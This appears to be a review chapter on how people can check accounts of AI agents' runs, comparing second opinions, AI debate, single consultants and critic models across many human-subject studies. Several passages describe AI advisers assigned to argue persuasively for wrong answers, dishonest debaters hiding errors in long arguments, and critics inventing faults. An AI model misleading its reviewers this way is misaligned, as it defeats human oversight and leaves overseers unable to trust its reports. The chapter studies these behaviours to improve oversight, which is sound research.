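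A compromise is to show one full account and, beside it, everything that only the other account mentions. How well this works depends on how many of those extra points matter. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) had five AI judges check 400 responses from an AI dental hygiene coach for made-up content. Only one judge flagged a problem in 67 of the responses (17%), and 39 of those lone flags came from GPT-6.1 Sol. At least one other judge agreed with 68% of GPT-6.1 Sol's flags, compared with 96% for Gemma-4-31B-it. Nobody had established which responses contained made-up content, so GPT-6.1 Sol's 39 lone flags may be real problems that the other judges missed, or they may be false alarms.

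*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) gives a reason not to dismiss a fault just because only one explainer reports it, even allowing for a likely bias in its results. Two models, from the GPT and Gemini families, looked for hallucinations in texts that people had already labelled, and human adjudicators re-examined cases where a model disagreed with the original label. In 83% of these cases in one dataset and 73% in the other, the adjudicators sided with the verdict that there was a hallucination. GPT flagged few hallucinations, and when its verdict matched neither Gemini's nor the original label, the adjudicators supported it in only 8% and 30% of cases. The paper notes that people tend to prefer the hallucination label once they see any sign of inconsistency, so these rates probably overstate how often the flags were right.

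### Panels of one, three and five advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba's *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) is the most direct test of how many AIs to consult. Its 348 participants each made 50 predictions of one kind: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater would want to meet their partner again. They answered before and after reading advice from one, three or five AIs. The test of panel size used 260 of the participants. The other 88 saw advisers with human faces and names, which made no difference to accuracy.

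The advisers were much simpler than an AI that explains an agent's run. Each was a decision tree, a small program that reaches a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions about the case. Each was right on 35 of the 50 cases. GPT-4o turned each tree's main reasons into a short explanation.

Three advisers were better than one in two of the three tasks. Average accuracy on incomes rose from 70.6% to 73.7%, and median accuracy on dating rose from 64% to 68%. There was no significant difference on reoffending. Five advisers were not significantly better than one in any task. The gains from three advisers are worth having but small, at one or two more correct answers in 50.

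Tsuchiya and Baba take the lack of further improvement as one sign that people were yielding to social pressure, since a simple majority vote should become more accurate as the panel grows. If the advisers' errors were independent, a majority vote would be right 78% of the time with three advisers and 84% with five. But all the trees learned from the same 500 cases, so they probably shared many errors, and a fourth and fifth tree may have added little. The experiment can't easily show whether improvement stopped because people had difficulty with five opinions or because the advisers were too similar.

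How far people followed the panel depended on whether it was unanimous. With three advisers:

| Task | Kept a right answer against a wrong panel: unanimous | Same, with one dissenter | Switched to the answer of a right panel: unanimous | Same, with one dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

One dissenting adviser made people much more likely to keep a right answer when the majority was wrong, but less likely to correct a wrong answer when the majority was right. In panels of five, people improved on their first answers when the advisers split four to one, but not when they split three to two. Some participants wrote that disagreement had confused them, and confidence fell after three-to-two splits on questions about incomes and reoffending.

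The researchers assigned panel sizes at random, but whether the advisers agreed depended on the case. Unanimous cases were probably easier or more typical, and people may have followed the panel more readily for that reason. Participants also had to read every adviser's explanation, because the experiment asked them afterwards which features it had mentioned. A parent with three accounts of an aquarium trip would not have to read them all.

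### Second opinions and dissent

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, tested how a second opinion affects people's reliance on AI advice in three preregistered experiments with 428, 516 and 336 people. Participants decided whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI that was right on 15 of them. In the first experiment, some also saw another person's judgment. This reduced overreliance on the AI but increased underreliance, and it didn't significantly change accuracy.

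The change in accuracy from a second opinion is

(share of wrong advice × fall in overreliance) − (share of right advice × rise in underreliance)

When 5 of 20 answers are wrong, overreliance must fall by three points to offset a one-point rise in underreliance. If a fifth of an agent's runs are faulty, it must fall by four. A reviewer who considers a missed fault far worse than a needless rejection might accept a smaller fall, but the interface would have made them more suspicious of every run without helping them tell good runs from bad.

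In the second experiment, Lu and colleagues told some participants that the second opinion came from another AI, although it was the same set of human judgments. The label made little difference overall. The group closest to a parallel design, which saw a supposed second AI that usually agreed with the first, did worst from a designer's point of view. Its overreliance didn't fall significantly, and its accuracy was significantly lower than with one opinion.

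In the third experiment, people saw a second opinion only if they asked for it. Among those who asked at least once and whose second opinions mostly agreed with the AI, overreliance fell without a significant rise in underreliance. These people chose to ask, so they may have been more careful than the rest. Still, a button that shows the second account is easy to add, and reviewers can skip that account when the first is enough.

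One reason for caution about these findings is that many participants must have weighed one opinion against another while barely looking at the film reviews. The reviews were 280 to 300 words long, and the median participant in the first experiment finished all 20 in 176 seconds, which would mean reading about 2,000 words a minute. Some people who review an agent's work may also compare opinions without opening the record.

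A second opinion can also include reasons. In *Dissenting Explanations* (2023), Reingold, Shen and Talati asked 178 people to judge whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine. Everyone saw the verdicts of a model that was wrong on 8 of the 20. One group saw only the verdicts, and another also saw the words behind them highlighted. A third group saw those highlights plus the opposite verdict from another model, with its own highlighted words. A fourth saw evidence for and against each verdict from the original model alone.

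The dissenting model significantly reduced overreliance compared with a single explanation (p < 0.001), and overall accuracy didn't fall significantly. People who saw evidence for and against from a single model overrelied significantly more than those who saw the dissenting model (p = 0.009). This supports using a separate explainer instead of asking one explainer to give both sides.

But the dissent seems to have worked by cancelling the first model's influence. Reingold and colleagues later had 45 people judge the same reviews without help, who were right 61% of the time. Their agreement with the first model, which they had not seen, was 0.115 as measured by Cohen's kappa. Seeing a single explanation raised agreement to 0.34, and adding the dissenting model brought it back to about the unaided level. The first model was right on only 60% of these 20 reviews, so ignoring it did not lower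 accuracy. The researchers had also picked only reviews on which the two models disagreed. With a more accurate first model, constant dissent might well have lowered accuracy.

Showing disagreement to the same reviewer may simply be the wrong use for it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) studies an alternative in which a person and an AI judge separately and a second person decides if they disagree. If people are right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and all judgments are independent, the final decision is right with probability

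ha + h²(1 − a) + (1 − h)ah

Tsuchiya and Baba's participants were right 64% of the time before seeing advice, and their AIs were right 70% of the time. With those values the formula gives about 73%, roughly what people achieved on the income task with three advisers. The second person would be needed for 44% of the cases, which is a lot of extra work, and shared errors would reduce the benefit. For agents' work, the reviewer could decide from one account while a separate explainer gives its own verdict on the run, and only the cases where they disagree would go to a colleague.

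### What is missing for agent runs

None of these experiments gave people accounts of an agent's run, and no published experiment appears to have done so. The gap matters because the advisers in these experiments always answered the question, so when one of three decision trees disagreed, the participant saw a contrary verdict. But when only one of two explainers mentions a guessed price, the reviewer has to decide whether the other checked the price and found no problem, treated it as unimportant, or missed it.

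Two accounts also take longer to read, which could cancel the benefit. Suppose a single account mentions 70% of faults and reviewers notice 60% of those, so they catch 42% of all faults. Two such accounts whose omissions correlate at 0.5 mention 80.5% of faults between them, so reviewers have to notice about 52% of those to catch as many. If the extra text makes them skim and they notice only half, they catch about 40% of all faults, fewer than with one account.

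An experiment could settle this fairly easily by planting faults in agents' records and giving reviewers either one account or two, with the same amount of time. A third group should get a single account as long as the two combined, because one explainer with twice the space will also leave out less. If the longer account works as well as the pair, the second explainer was unnecessary.

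## Do people judge better after AIs argue both sides?

When two separate accounts contradict each other, the parent still has to work out which one is right. In a debate, each AI can answer the other, and the parent decides after reading the exchange. Researchers have tested this with people since 2022, mostly on questions about short stories and scientific facts. None of the experiments below involved an agent's run, so their results apply to accounts of runs only by analogy.

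### How a debate about a run works

Suppose the parent doubts the child's ticket price. The question for debate could be "Did the agent take the child's price from the aquarium's website?" Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used rules that would fit this case with few changes:

- One AI has to argue for "yes" and another for "no", whatever they would have answered themselves.
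- Both can read the whole record. The judge sees only what they write.
- In each of three rounds, both write up to 150 words at the same time, having read the earlier rounds.
- They can quote the record. A program marks a quotation as verified only if it matches the text exactly, and the judge has instructions to trust only verified quotations.
- After the last round, the judge picks an answer.

The "yes" side might quote the agent's closing note, "all prices confirmed". The "no" side could quote an earlier remark where the agent said it had found no youth price and would estimate one. The "yes" side would then have to explain that remark or quote a page that lists the price.

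In the matching consultancy, a single AI writes up to 300 words in each of three rounds, so the judge reads as much argument as in the debate. The AI argues for the wrong answer half the time.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, let the judge decide when to stop. After each round, their judges gave a probability for each answer and could ask for another round. Their final score was

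S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability they gave the correct answer and t is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who stops immediately scores −0.32 for giving the correct answer 80%, −1 for giving it 50% and −4.3 for giving it 5%. Judges do best by reporting how sure they really are, and by stopping when another round is unlikely to tell them much.

### Is it easier to refute a lie than to keep one up?

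Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed debate between AIs in 2018, based their case on the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. An AI making a false claim has to defend it against everything its opponent can find in the record, and the opponent may need only one passage to refute it. Irving and his colleagues meant debate mainly as a way to train AI systems, since an AI that keeps losing with false claims should learn to stop making them. An interface for reviewers only requires that lying be harder than refuting a lie, whether or not the AIs learn from losing.

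The main objection is that a dishonest debater can hide an error in an argument too large to check. Suppose the dispute is about whether an agent's program is correct, and one AI defends it with 200 small steps, one of them wrong. Its opponent may be able to tell that the conclusion is false without being able to find the bad step. To the judge, this looks like a detailed argument against a vague complaint. Yet even if each step is independently 99.5% likely to be right, the chance that all 200 are right is only

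0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover–estimator debate as a reply. One AI breaks its argument into smaller claims. The second AI estimates how likely each claim is to be true, so it no longer has to find the false one. The first AI then picks an estimate it disputes, and the two repeat the process for that claim. The proof that an honest AI can win depends on assumptions about how the claims fit together, and doesn't show whether a parent could follow such a debate.

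A simpler reply is that many disputes about a run don't need a long argument. For example, whether the agent saw a child's price depends on a few lines of the record. The objection is stronger for questions like whether the agent wrote a large program correctly, which may well depend on hundreds of steps.

The experiments with people provide little evidence about errors of this kind, because the debaters could read the whole text, but they do show a simpler kind of hiding. Michael and colleagues attributed 52% of the mistakes in consultancy to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. In debates, 46% of the mistakes involved an honest debater who missed an important argument or passage. In 33%, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their mind, before either debater could respond to the judge's reasoning.

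### Debates about a text the judge can't see

The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had people who knew a long text write persuasive arguments for a right and a wrong answer. Readers who hadn't seen the full text did no better with these arguments than without them. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by the same group, added a round of counter-arguments, but the arguments still made little difference to how well readers did.

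Michael and colleagues' experiment a year later was the first to show a benefit on a realistic task. Nineteen people served as debaters and judges, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. The debaters argued about science-fiction stories that the judge couldn't read. Each could quote up to 250 characters per turn, so the two together could reveal at most 1.8% of an average story in a round. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter.

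The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers added consultancy four months into the study, when some judges had had more practice. If anything, that should have helped consultancy. A bigger reservation about applying the result to AI-written accounts is that the 84% came from human debaters. When GPT-4 took their place, debate was no better than consultancy.

Khan and colleagues found that human judges were right 88% of the time after AI debates, 78% after consultancies and 60% with only the question and the two answers. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts of each argument and chose the one most likely to persuade. The judges were better prepared than most reviewers would be. Thirty people completed training and a test, and the researchers kept 21 based on their agreement with each other and the quality of their explanations.

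In the study's tests with AI judges, choosing more persuasive drafts made the judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. Michael and colleagues saw the same pattern when they compared human debaters with GPT-4. If this holds for reviewers, more persuasive writing would make a single account more likely to mislead them, but would help them find the truth when AIs argue both sides.

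Some of the benefit of debate may come just from hearing both sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tested this with an AI judge by adding "double consultancy", in which two AIs argue for opposite answers without responding to each other.

| Questions | One consultant | Two consultants, no replies | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
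| Hard | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

On easy questions, adding the second side accounted for nearly all of the gain. On hard ones, it accounted for 5.3 of the 9 points, and the replies accounted for the other 3.7. A designer could therefore get much of the benefit by having two AIs write opposing cases without replying to each other, which is simpler to build and quicker to read.

### Debates about facts

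A single AI can also write both cases. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, the earlier fact-checking experiment with ChatGPT, tested explanations that argued for and against each claim. These reduced overreliance compared with one-sided explanations, but did not significantly outperform showing people passages from search results. Adding one-sided explanations to the search results didn't help either.

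Real disputes are harder to judge when people already have an opinion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited 68 people as judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. In 448 debates and 448 consultancies, they judged claims such as whether homemade masks block particles less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued over three rounds and cited sources, and the judges could ask questions.

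People's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Among people with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15 points higher with debate than with consultancy. Among sceptics it was about 5 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debate sessions.

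Debate also led to better calibration than consultancy, but calibration was still mediocre. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). It was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Lower is better, and someone who always claimed to be 50% sure would score 0.25.

The newest evidence comes from Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They gave people pairs of opposing statements about topics such as quantum computers and black holes, with arguments by Claude Opus 4.5. With debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

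The study had 507 participants, but those results come from 92 people who read a debate and 80 who talked to a consultant. In the debate group, 19 people went from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. In the consultancy group, 16 improved and 18 got worse. Most of the gain from debate came from people who started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that nobody has built an operational quantum computer. They went from 9 right answers out of 45 to 20.

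The 16-point gain is probably an overestimate, because the debate group started unusually low. Its final score, 53 right answers out of 92, isn't reliably better than the 50% expected from guessing. But two other groups also read debates before discussing them, and their accuracy rose by 11.0 and 3.8 points. Combining all three groups, 324 people in total, gives a smaller rise, from 48% to 59%, based on counts reconstructed from the percentages.

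An AI judge could save the parent from reading the debate, but the results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, which would explain why models that already knew most of the answers gained little. It wouldn't explain why some models did worse with debate, so a developer would have to test each AI judge before relying on it.

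### What are the gains measured against?

Each study compares debate with something different, and the comparison that matters most to a reviewer is the one researchers have made least.

| Study | Before help, or without it | After consultancy | After debate | Reading the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | about 50% | 74% | 84% | not measured |
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% or more |
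| Rahman and colleagues | 61–63% | 60% | 70% | not measured |
| Carro and colleagues | 41% (debate), 51% (consultancy) | 49% | 58% | not measured |

The gap between debate and consultancy is nine or ten points in every row, which is fairly consistent for such different tasks. In Carro and colleagues' study, though, the gap in final accuracy could be due to chance (by a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval runs from −6 to 24 points).

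But consultancy is a weak rival because the consultant is wrong half the time. Rahman and colleagues report results separately for right and wrong consultants, which makes it possible to estimate what a more reliable one would do. Their judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth and 37% when it didn't. If people behaved the same way with a consultant that was right a share q of the time, their accuracy would be

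0.84q + 0.37(1 − q)

which passes debate's 70% once q is about 0.7. An explainer that is right more than 70% of the time could therefore produce more accurate judgments alone than in a debate.

That doesn't make it better at exposing faults. Suppose 20 of 100 runs are faulty and a single AI always argues that the run is sound. Suppose also that debate is equally accurate for sound and faulty runs, which Rahman and colleagues' overall figure doesn't show.

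| | Faults caught (of 20) | Sound runs rejected (of 80) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI arguing that the run is sound | 7.5 | 12.9 | 74.6% |
| Debate | 14.0 | 23.9 | 70.1% |

On these assumptions, debate nearly doubles both the fault detection rate and the false rejection rate. It would be worth using only where a missed fault does much more harm than a false rejection.

The last column of the first table matters most for agents' work. Judges in the story experiments couldn't read the text, because the researchers wanted to imitate a person supervising an AI that knows more than they do. The parent, by contrast, can open the record but doesn't want to read all of it. The 89% for people with the text comes from an older study. Khan and colleagues treat it as a lower limit, because they kept only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly, so debate at best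 did about as well as reading the story.

Debate would still be useful if it were much quicker than reading the source, which is likely for a long story and less certain for an agent's run. Rahman and colleagues' sessions took about 11 minutes each, while looking up the price of a child's ticket takes perhaps two. A useful experiment would give one group a debate and another the record with a good search box, and allow both the same time.

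### One adviser who is always wrong

The usual alternative to debate is a conversation with one explainer. The parent asks whether the child's price is right, and the explainer defends its account. This feels like checking, and people might expect to eventually notice if the explainer is unreliable.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested that expectation in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 questions on physics, logic, probability and general knowledge, then discussed five of them with an adviser. For some participants, the adviser was an AI that argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's own answer.

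People who weren't told the right answers didn't learn to distrust an adviser that was always wrong. In the second experiment, where the last question was one they were unsure about, 89% adopted the answer of the adviser that had always been wrong, compared with 90% for the one that had always been right. The third experiment used questions that people had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The adviser with the bad record changed 48% of people's answers and one with a perfect record changed 38%, a difference that could be chance.

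Telling people the right answer after each conversation made a large difference. In the third experiment, the always-wrong adviser's success at persuading people fell to 21%, while the always-right one persuaded 67%. But even with this feedback, when people in the first experiment were unsure themselves, 61% followed an adviser that had been wrong four times, though they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7 on average.

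Much of the persuasion came from the conversation itself. When the third experiment replaced the conversation with a one-line message stating an answer, people without feedback switched to the wrong answer only 16% to 19% of the time. A reviewer who can question an explainer can therefore do worse than one who reads only a bare claim, if the explainer is wrong and argues well.

These experiments also test whether the truth has an advantage when nobody argues against a lie. Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that AI advisers were only about 1 point more persuasive for true answers than for false ones when the participant was 50% sure, and about 17 points when the participant was 90% sure. Someone who doesn't know what a child's ticket costs is therefore almost as easy to persuade of a false price as of the true one. An opponent who has read the ticket page might help them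 reject the false price, but the experiments had no debate condition.

Unlike an ordinary explainer, the advisers had instructions to argue for an assigned answer. The participants also weren't paid for accuracy, and conversations in the first experiment lasted a little over a minute on average. People reviewing something they care about may argue back for longer. But even without such instructions, an explainer that treats the agent's guess as correct would defend it, and in daily life the parent rarely finds out who was right.

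### Quoting the record

Without verified quotations, a debate can be just two fluent writers contradicting each other. In one of Carro and colleagues' debates, one side pointed to Concorde's passenger service, which began in 1976, and the other said nobody had achieved reliable supersonic commercial flight. A reader who had never heard of Concorde couldn't tell which side was making things up. Judges did much better in the experiments where debaters could quote a text, but the tasks differed too much to credit quotation for the improvement.

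Text logs suit this kind of checking because a program can instantly match a quotation to a line of the record. But an exact match shows only that the words appear there, so "All prices confirmed" would pass even though it is the agent's own narration. As with linked claims, the software should therefore show who or what produced each quotation. It should also open each quotation in its place in the record, so the judge can see whether the next line contradicts it. Screenshots need a different method, such as showing the quoted part of the image.

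Debate may also help reveal omissions, which links can't show, though none of the experiments covered here has tested this. If one AI falsely claims that the agent never checked the price for Washington residents, its opponent can disprove the claim by quoting the record. So if a capable opponent with the whole record can't find such a quotation, that is decent evidence that the agent never checked. This works only if the record is complete and the opponent really tries.

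### Choosing the question

In every experiment above, the researchers supplied two opposing answers, one of which was right. A question like "Did the child's price come from the aquarium's website?" fits this format, but "Did anything go wrong?" doesn't, because "yes" could refer to many different faults. The AI arguing "yes" would have to pick a fault, or invent one if the run was sound. Its opponent would have 150 words per round to defend everything the agent did.

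"Is the total saving right?" is better, but it still combines several questions. The judge may hear about the pass in one round and the toddler in the next, without either side finishing an argument. The two answers also need to cover all the possibilities. If one AI argues for a saving of $60 and the other for $80, the parent will pick one even if the right figure is $100. An interface for real disputes should offer "neither" as an answer, which none of these experiments did.

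Debating every claim in an account as a yes-or-no question would take far too long. At 11 minutes each, 30 claims would take five and a half hours. A debate is therefore worth starting when a particular claim is in doubt and matters enough to argue about. For the child's price, a person or a system would first have to suspect that it was wrong.

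## Does an account written to find fault help people catch real faults?

In the aquarium example, a critic can give the parent a reason to doubt the child's price by claiming that no page the agent visited lists a price for a five-year-old.

People use "adversarial" both for this design, in which a critic helps reviewers find faults, and for a quite different one, in which the system deliberately shows reviewers a few false accounts to test whether they are checking. These false accounts may mislead reviewers who don't catch them. There is much more evidence about critics than about false accounts.

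### What makes a charge checkable

Like any other claim, a critic's accusation needs a link to the record, and sometimes that link is easy to provide. For the child's price, the critic can link to the ticket page where the agent found no such price and to the later step where it added $20 to the total. The parent can check both in seconds.

Charges about omissions are harder to check because no single passage can confirm them. If the critic claims that the agent never ticked the box for Washington residents, the parent has to check the whole record, since one tick anywhere would refute the claim. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged AI-written reviews of research papers. One expert thought the AI's charge that a paper's authors had skipped a check seemed right, but couldn't be certain without reading all of their code. In another case, the same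 expert tested a charge with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, which meant relying on one AI to check another. A critic can make such charges easier to check by linking to every place where the missing step should have been.

A critic may also raise true but trivial points, which give the parent more to read. For example, it might point out that the agent didn't look up the cost of parking, even though the parent hadn't asked about it.

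### Critics of summaries and code

An early test used summaries, which are closer to accounts of agents' work than the material in most later tests. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had paid labellers look for flaws in short summaries of stories and articles. Labellers working alone found flaws in 54% of the AI-written summaries, while those who also saw up to eight critiques by a language model found flaws in 78%.

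More complaints don't necessarily mean more real flaws, so the researchers also used summaries in which human writers had deliberately planted a subtle flaw. Labellers found that flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the critiques. The writers judged 73% of the complaints valid when labellers worked alone and 71% when they had the critiques. Because labellers complained more with the critiques, valid complaints rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

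Most of the model's critiques were about something the summary had left out, which is encouraging because links can't reveal what an account omits. But labellers with the model's help still missed more than half of the intended flaws, even though their job was to find flaws and they had no time limit. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that their models could sometimes detect that a summary was flawed without being able to describe the flaw. Work may therefore still be flawed when a critic reports nothing.

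Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) tested critics on code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and recorded each one. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, then reviewed the programs, spending about 50 minutes on each. Both ordinary ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model OpenAI had trained for the job, caught many more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did.

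The researchers also had contractors start from CriticGPT's comments and edit them. On naturally occurring bugs in ChatGPT's code, these contractors wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. Their reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but more than those of contractors working alone. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added new ones, so they seem to have helped mainly by removing bad comments.

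CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated flawless, and a second contractor rechecked those in which it reported a problem. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When contractors rechecked "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly poor ratings to only 6%. The 24% is easy to overrate, though, because it covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. In the other 76% of flagged answers, the reported problem didn't convince the contractor that the answer was much worse.

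Critics didn't significantly help in a harder test, where contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a programming-competition problem was correct. The critics couldn't spot the bugs. Models have become far better at programming since 2024, so this result is weak evidence of what a critic would find today. A more lasting limitation is that the main tests used only code with known bugs, so they can't show how often a critic would lead people to reject correct code.

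### Flagging unmet requirements in court

A newer trial measured both kinds of error. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, an American court can issue a default judgment, which is a ruling for the other side without hearing a defence. Court staff in Los Angeles first spend about four minutes checking each case against more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment, and found that 4% had defects serious enough to rule it out entirely.

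They then built an assistant on GPT-4.1 that judges whether a case meets each of seven requirements, such as proof of who owns the debt. It explains each verdict and links to the relevant passages, highlighted in the original documents. It also reports the requirements that a case meets, which makes it milder than a pure critic. Sixty-six law students reviewed cases with or without the assistant, and the results cover 204 case reviews in each group.

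The counts below are calculated from the precision and recall that the paper gives for each requirement. They reproduce the reported 5.3-point rise in average accuracy.

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Unmet requirements caught (of 89) | 67 (75%) | 75 (84%) |
| Met requirements wrongly rejected (of 1,339) | 145 (11%) | 77 (6%) |
| Share of all rejections that were wrong | 68% | 51% |
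| Average time per requirement | 49 s | 37 s |
| Unmet requirements caught per hour | 3.4 | 5.2 |

Although the assistant flags defects, its main effect was to prevent wrong rejections. Students who used it made 76 fewer errors, and 68 of the avoided errors were wrong rejections. A likely reason is that students without it sometimes missed evidence in about 55 pages of documents and concluded that it wasn't there, whereas the assistant linked to it. The assistant helped most with requirements that involve searching many pages for a date, an amount or an address.

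The evidence on catching defects is weaker, because the increase from 67 to 75 catches out of 89 could be chance. Six of the eight extra catches involved one requirement, that the creditor mustn't ask for more than it claimed in its original complaint. Wrong rejections on that requirement also rose, from 13 to 18.

Students who used the assistant were right about 93.6% of the time, and the assistant alone was right about 92.7% of the time. Worledge and colleagues don't claim this difference is significant. Students corrected most of the assistant's wrong verdicts, but they also accepted a few in cases that students without it would probably have judged correctly.

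Only about 6% of the requirements in this trial were unmet, a much more realistic rate than the 50% common in other experiments. The students were less typical of court staff, because they were new to the work, had up to ten minutes per case, and rejected readily. The court had rejected none of a sample of 92 requests, although six had major defects. For reviewers who approve nearly everything, the assistant might prevent fewer wrong rejections and help them catch more defects.

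A bigger obstacle to applying the result to agents is that the law had already listed the requirements. For the aquarium trip, somebody would have to write the list, and they might not think to include the price for Washington residents.

### Do reviewers look beyond the flagged places?

A checklist leads every reviewer through the same questions, but a critic's list of charges may make people stop looking where the list stops. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this with 29 experienced developers, who reviewed small programs in which the researchers had planted problems. The experiment compared 24 reviews from each of three starting points:

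- an empty page;
- a review by GPT-4;
- a review that listed every planted problem, which the researchers had prepared but presented as AI-generated.

GPT-4's reviews contained an average of 42% of the planted problems. Developers who started from them finished with a median of 50%, exactly the same as developers who started from nothing. If the developers had searched as well as they would have alone and then added GPT-4's finds, they should have done much better. With independent misses, they would have found about

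1 − (1 − 0.42) × (1 − 0.50) = 71%

The study is small, and by its regression GPT-4's review could have anywhere from halved to doubled the odds of finding a given problem, which corresponds to a detection rate between about 33% and 66%. Even the top of that range is below 71%, so people probably searched less well when they had the AI's list.

Other measures fit this explanation. Developers working alone reported an average of 7.7 problems. Those who started from GPT-4's review kept, on average, 7.1 of its 8.8 problems and added about 4.7 of their own. Many of the problems in GPT-4's reviews were minor. Together, the reviews written from scratch commented on 484 different lines of code, while those that started from GPT-4's review commented on 371. Tufano and colleagues point out that developers given a review mostly focused on the lines it had flagged.

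The AI's list didn't save time either. Reviews took an average of 42 minutes from scratch, 56 with GPT-4's review and 57 with the complete list, though these differences weren't statistically significant. Average confidence was nearly the same in all three groups, at 3.5 to 3.8 out of 5, so a list of possible problems may give less false reassurance than Magentic-UI's green ticks.

GPT-4 is an old model, and a current critic would miss fewer problems, but the narrowing of attention still matters for the ones it does miss. As of October 2026, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) still cites this experiment as its main warning against trusting AI reviews too much. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled studies of automation bias in reviewing AI-written code, so the question is still open.

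Experience in companies also suggests that critics add work. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests (proposed changes to a program). Developers acted on many of the AI's comments, but some comments were faulty or irrelevant. On average the requests also took longer to close, though the delay may have had other causes. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026), apparently describing the same study, reports that developers resolved 73.8% of the comments.

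A randomised trial at Meta gives better evidence of cause. In *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), an AI turned reviewers' comments into suggested fixes. Reviews took longer when reviewers could see the fixes, because reviewers felt responsible for checking them too. Collapsing the fixes for reviewers, while still showing them to the code's authors, removed the delay. An interface could also collapse a critic's minor criticisms by default to avoid slowing reviewers down.

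Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after people have finished their own. They didn't test this, and it wouldn't save time. But reviewers would still search for faults themselves and then add the ones the critic found, which might bring an interface closer to 71%. For an agent's run, the reviewer could write down any doubts before opening the critic's account.

### Devil's advocates

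A devil's advocate argues against a decision that a person or group is about to make, whether or not they have found anything wrong with it. People do this job badly, partly because they struggle to defend views they don't hold and partly because colleagues come to dislike them. An AI can take the role so that no one has to risk being disliked for it.

In the most relevant experiment, Chiang and colleagues gave groups an AI devil's advocate while they decided whether to follow another AI's predictions of risk. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026) reports that the groups examined the information more carefully and that their decisions could improve under the right conditions. These findings may not apply to one person reviewing a long record, because that task differs from discussing a prediction in a group.

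Han and Martelaro ran an experiment with 45 design students who were redesigning a website for reporting problems such as potholes. After a first draft, some students reflected on their own, some read steps for thinking through conflicts between the people affected, and some faced an AI that objected on those people's behalf. Both the steps and the AI led students to reconsider more and make more improvements than reflection alone. Students with the AI also produced and discarded more ideas than those with the steps.

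The task had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether anyone caught a fault. It does show that written instructions are a useful comparison, because much of an AI critic's apparent benefit may come from prompting people to think again. A page of questions such as "Where did each price come from?" is much cheaper than a critic and carries no risk of invented faults. A trial of a critic for agents' work should include a group that gets such a page.

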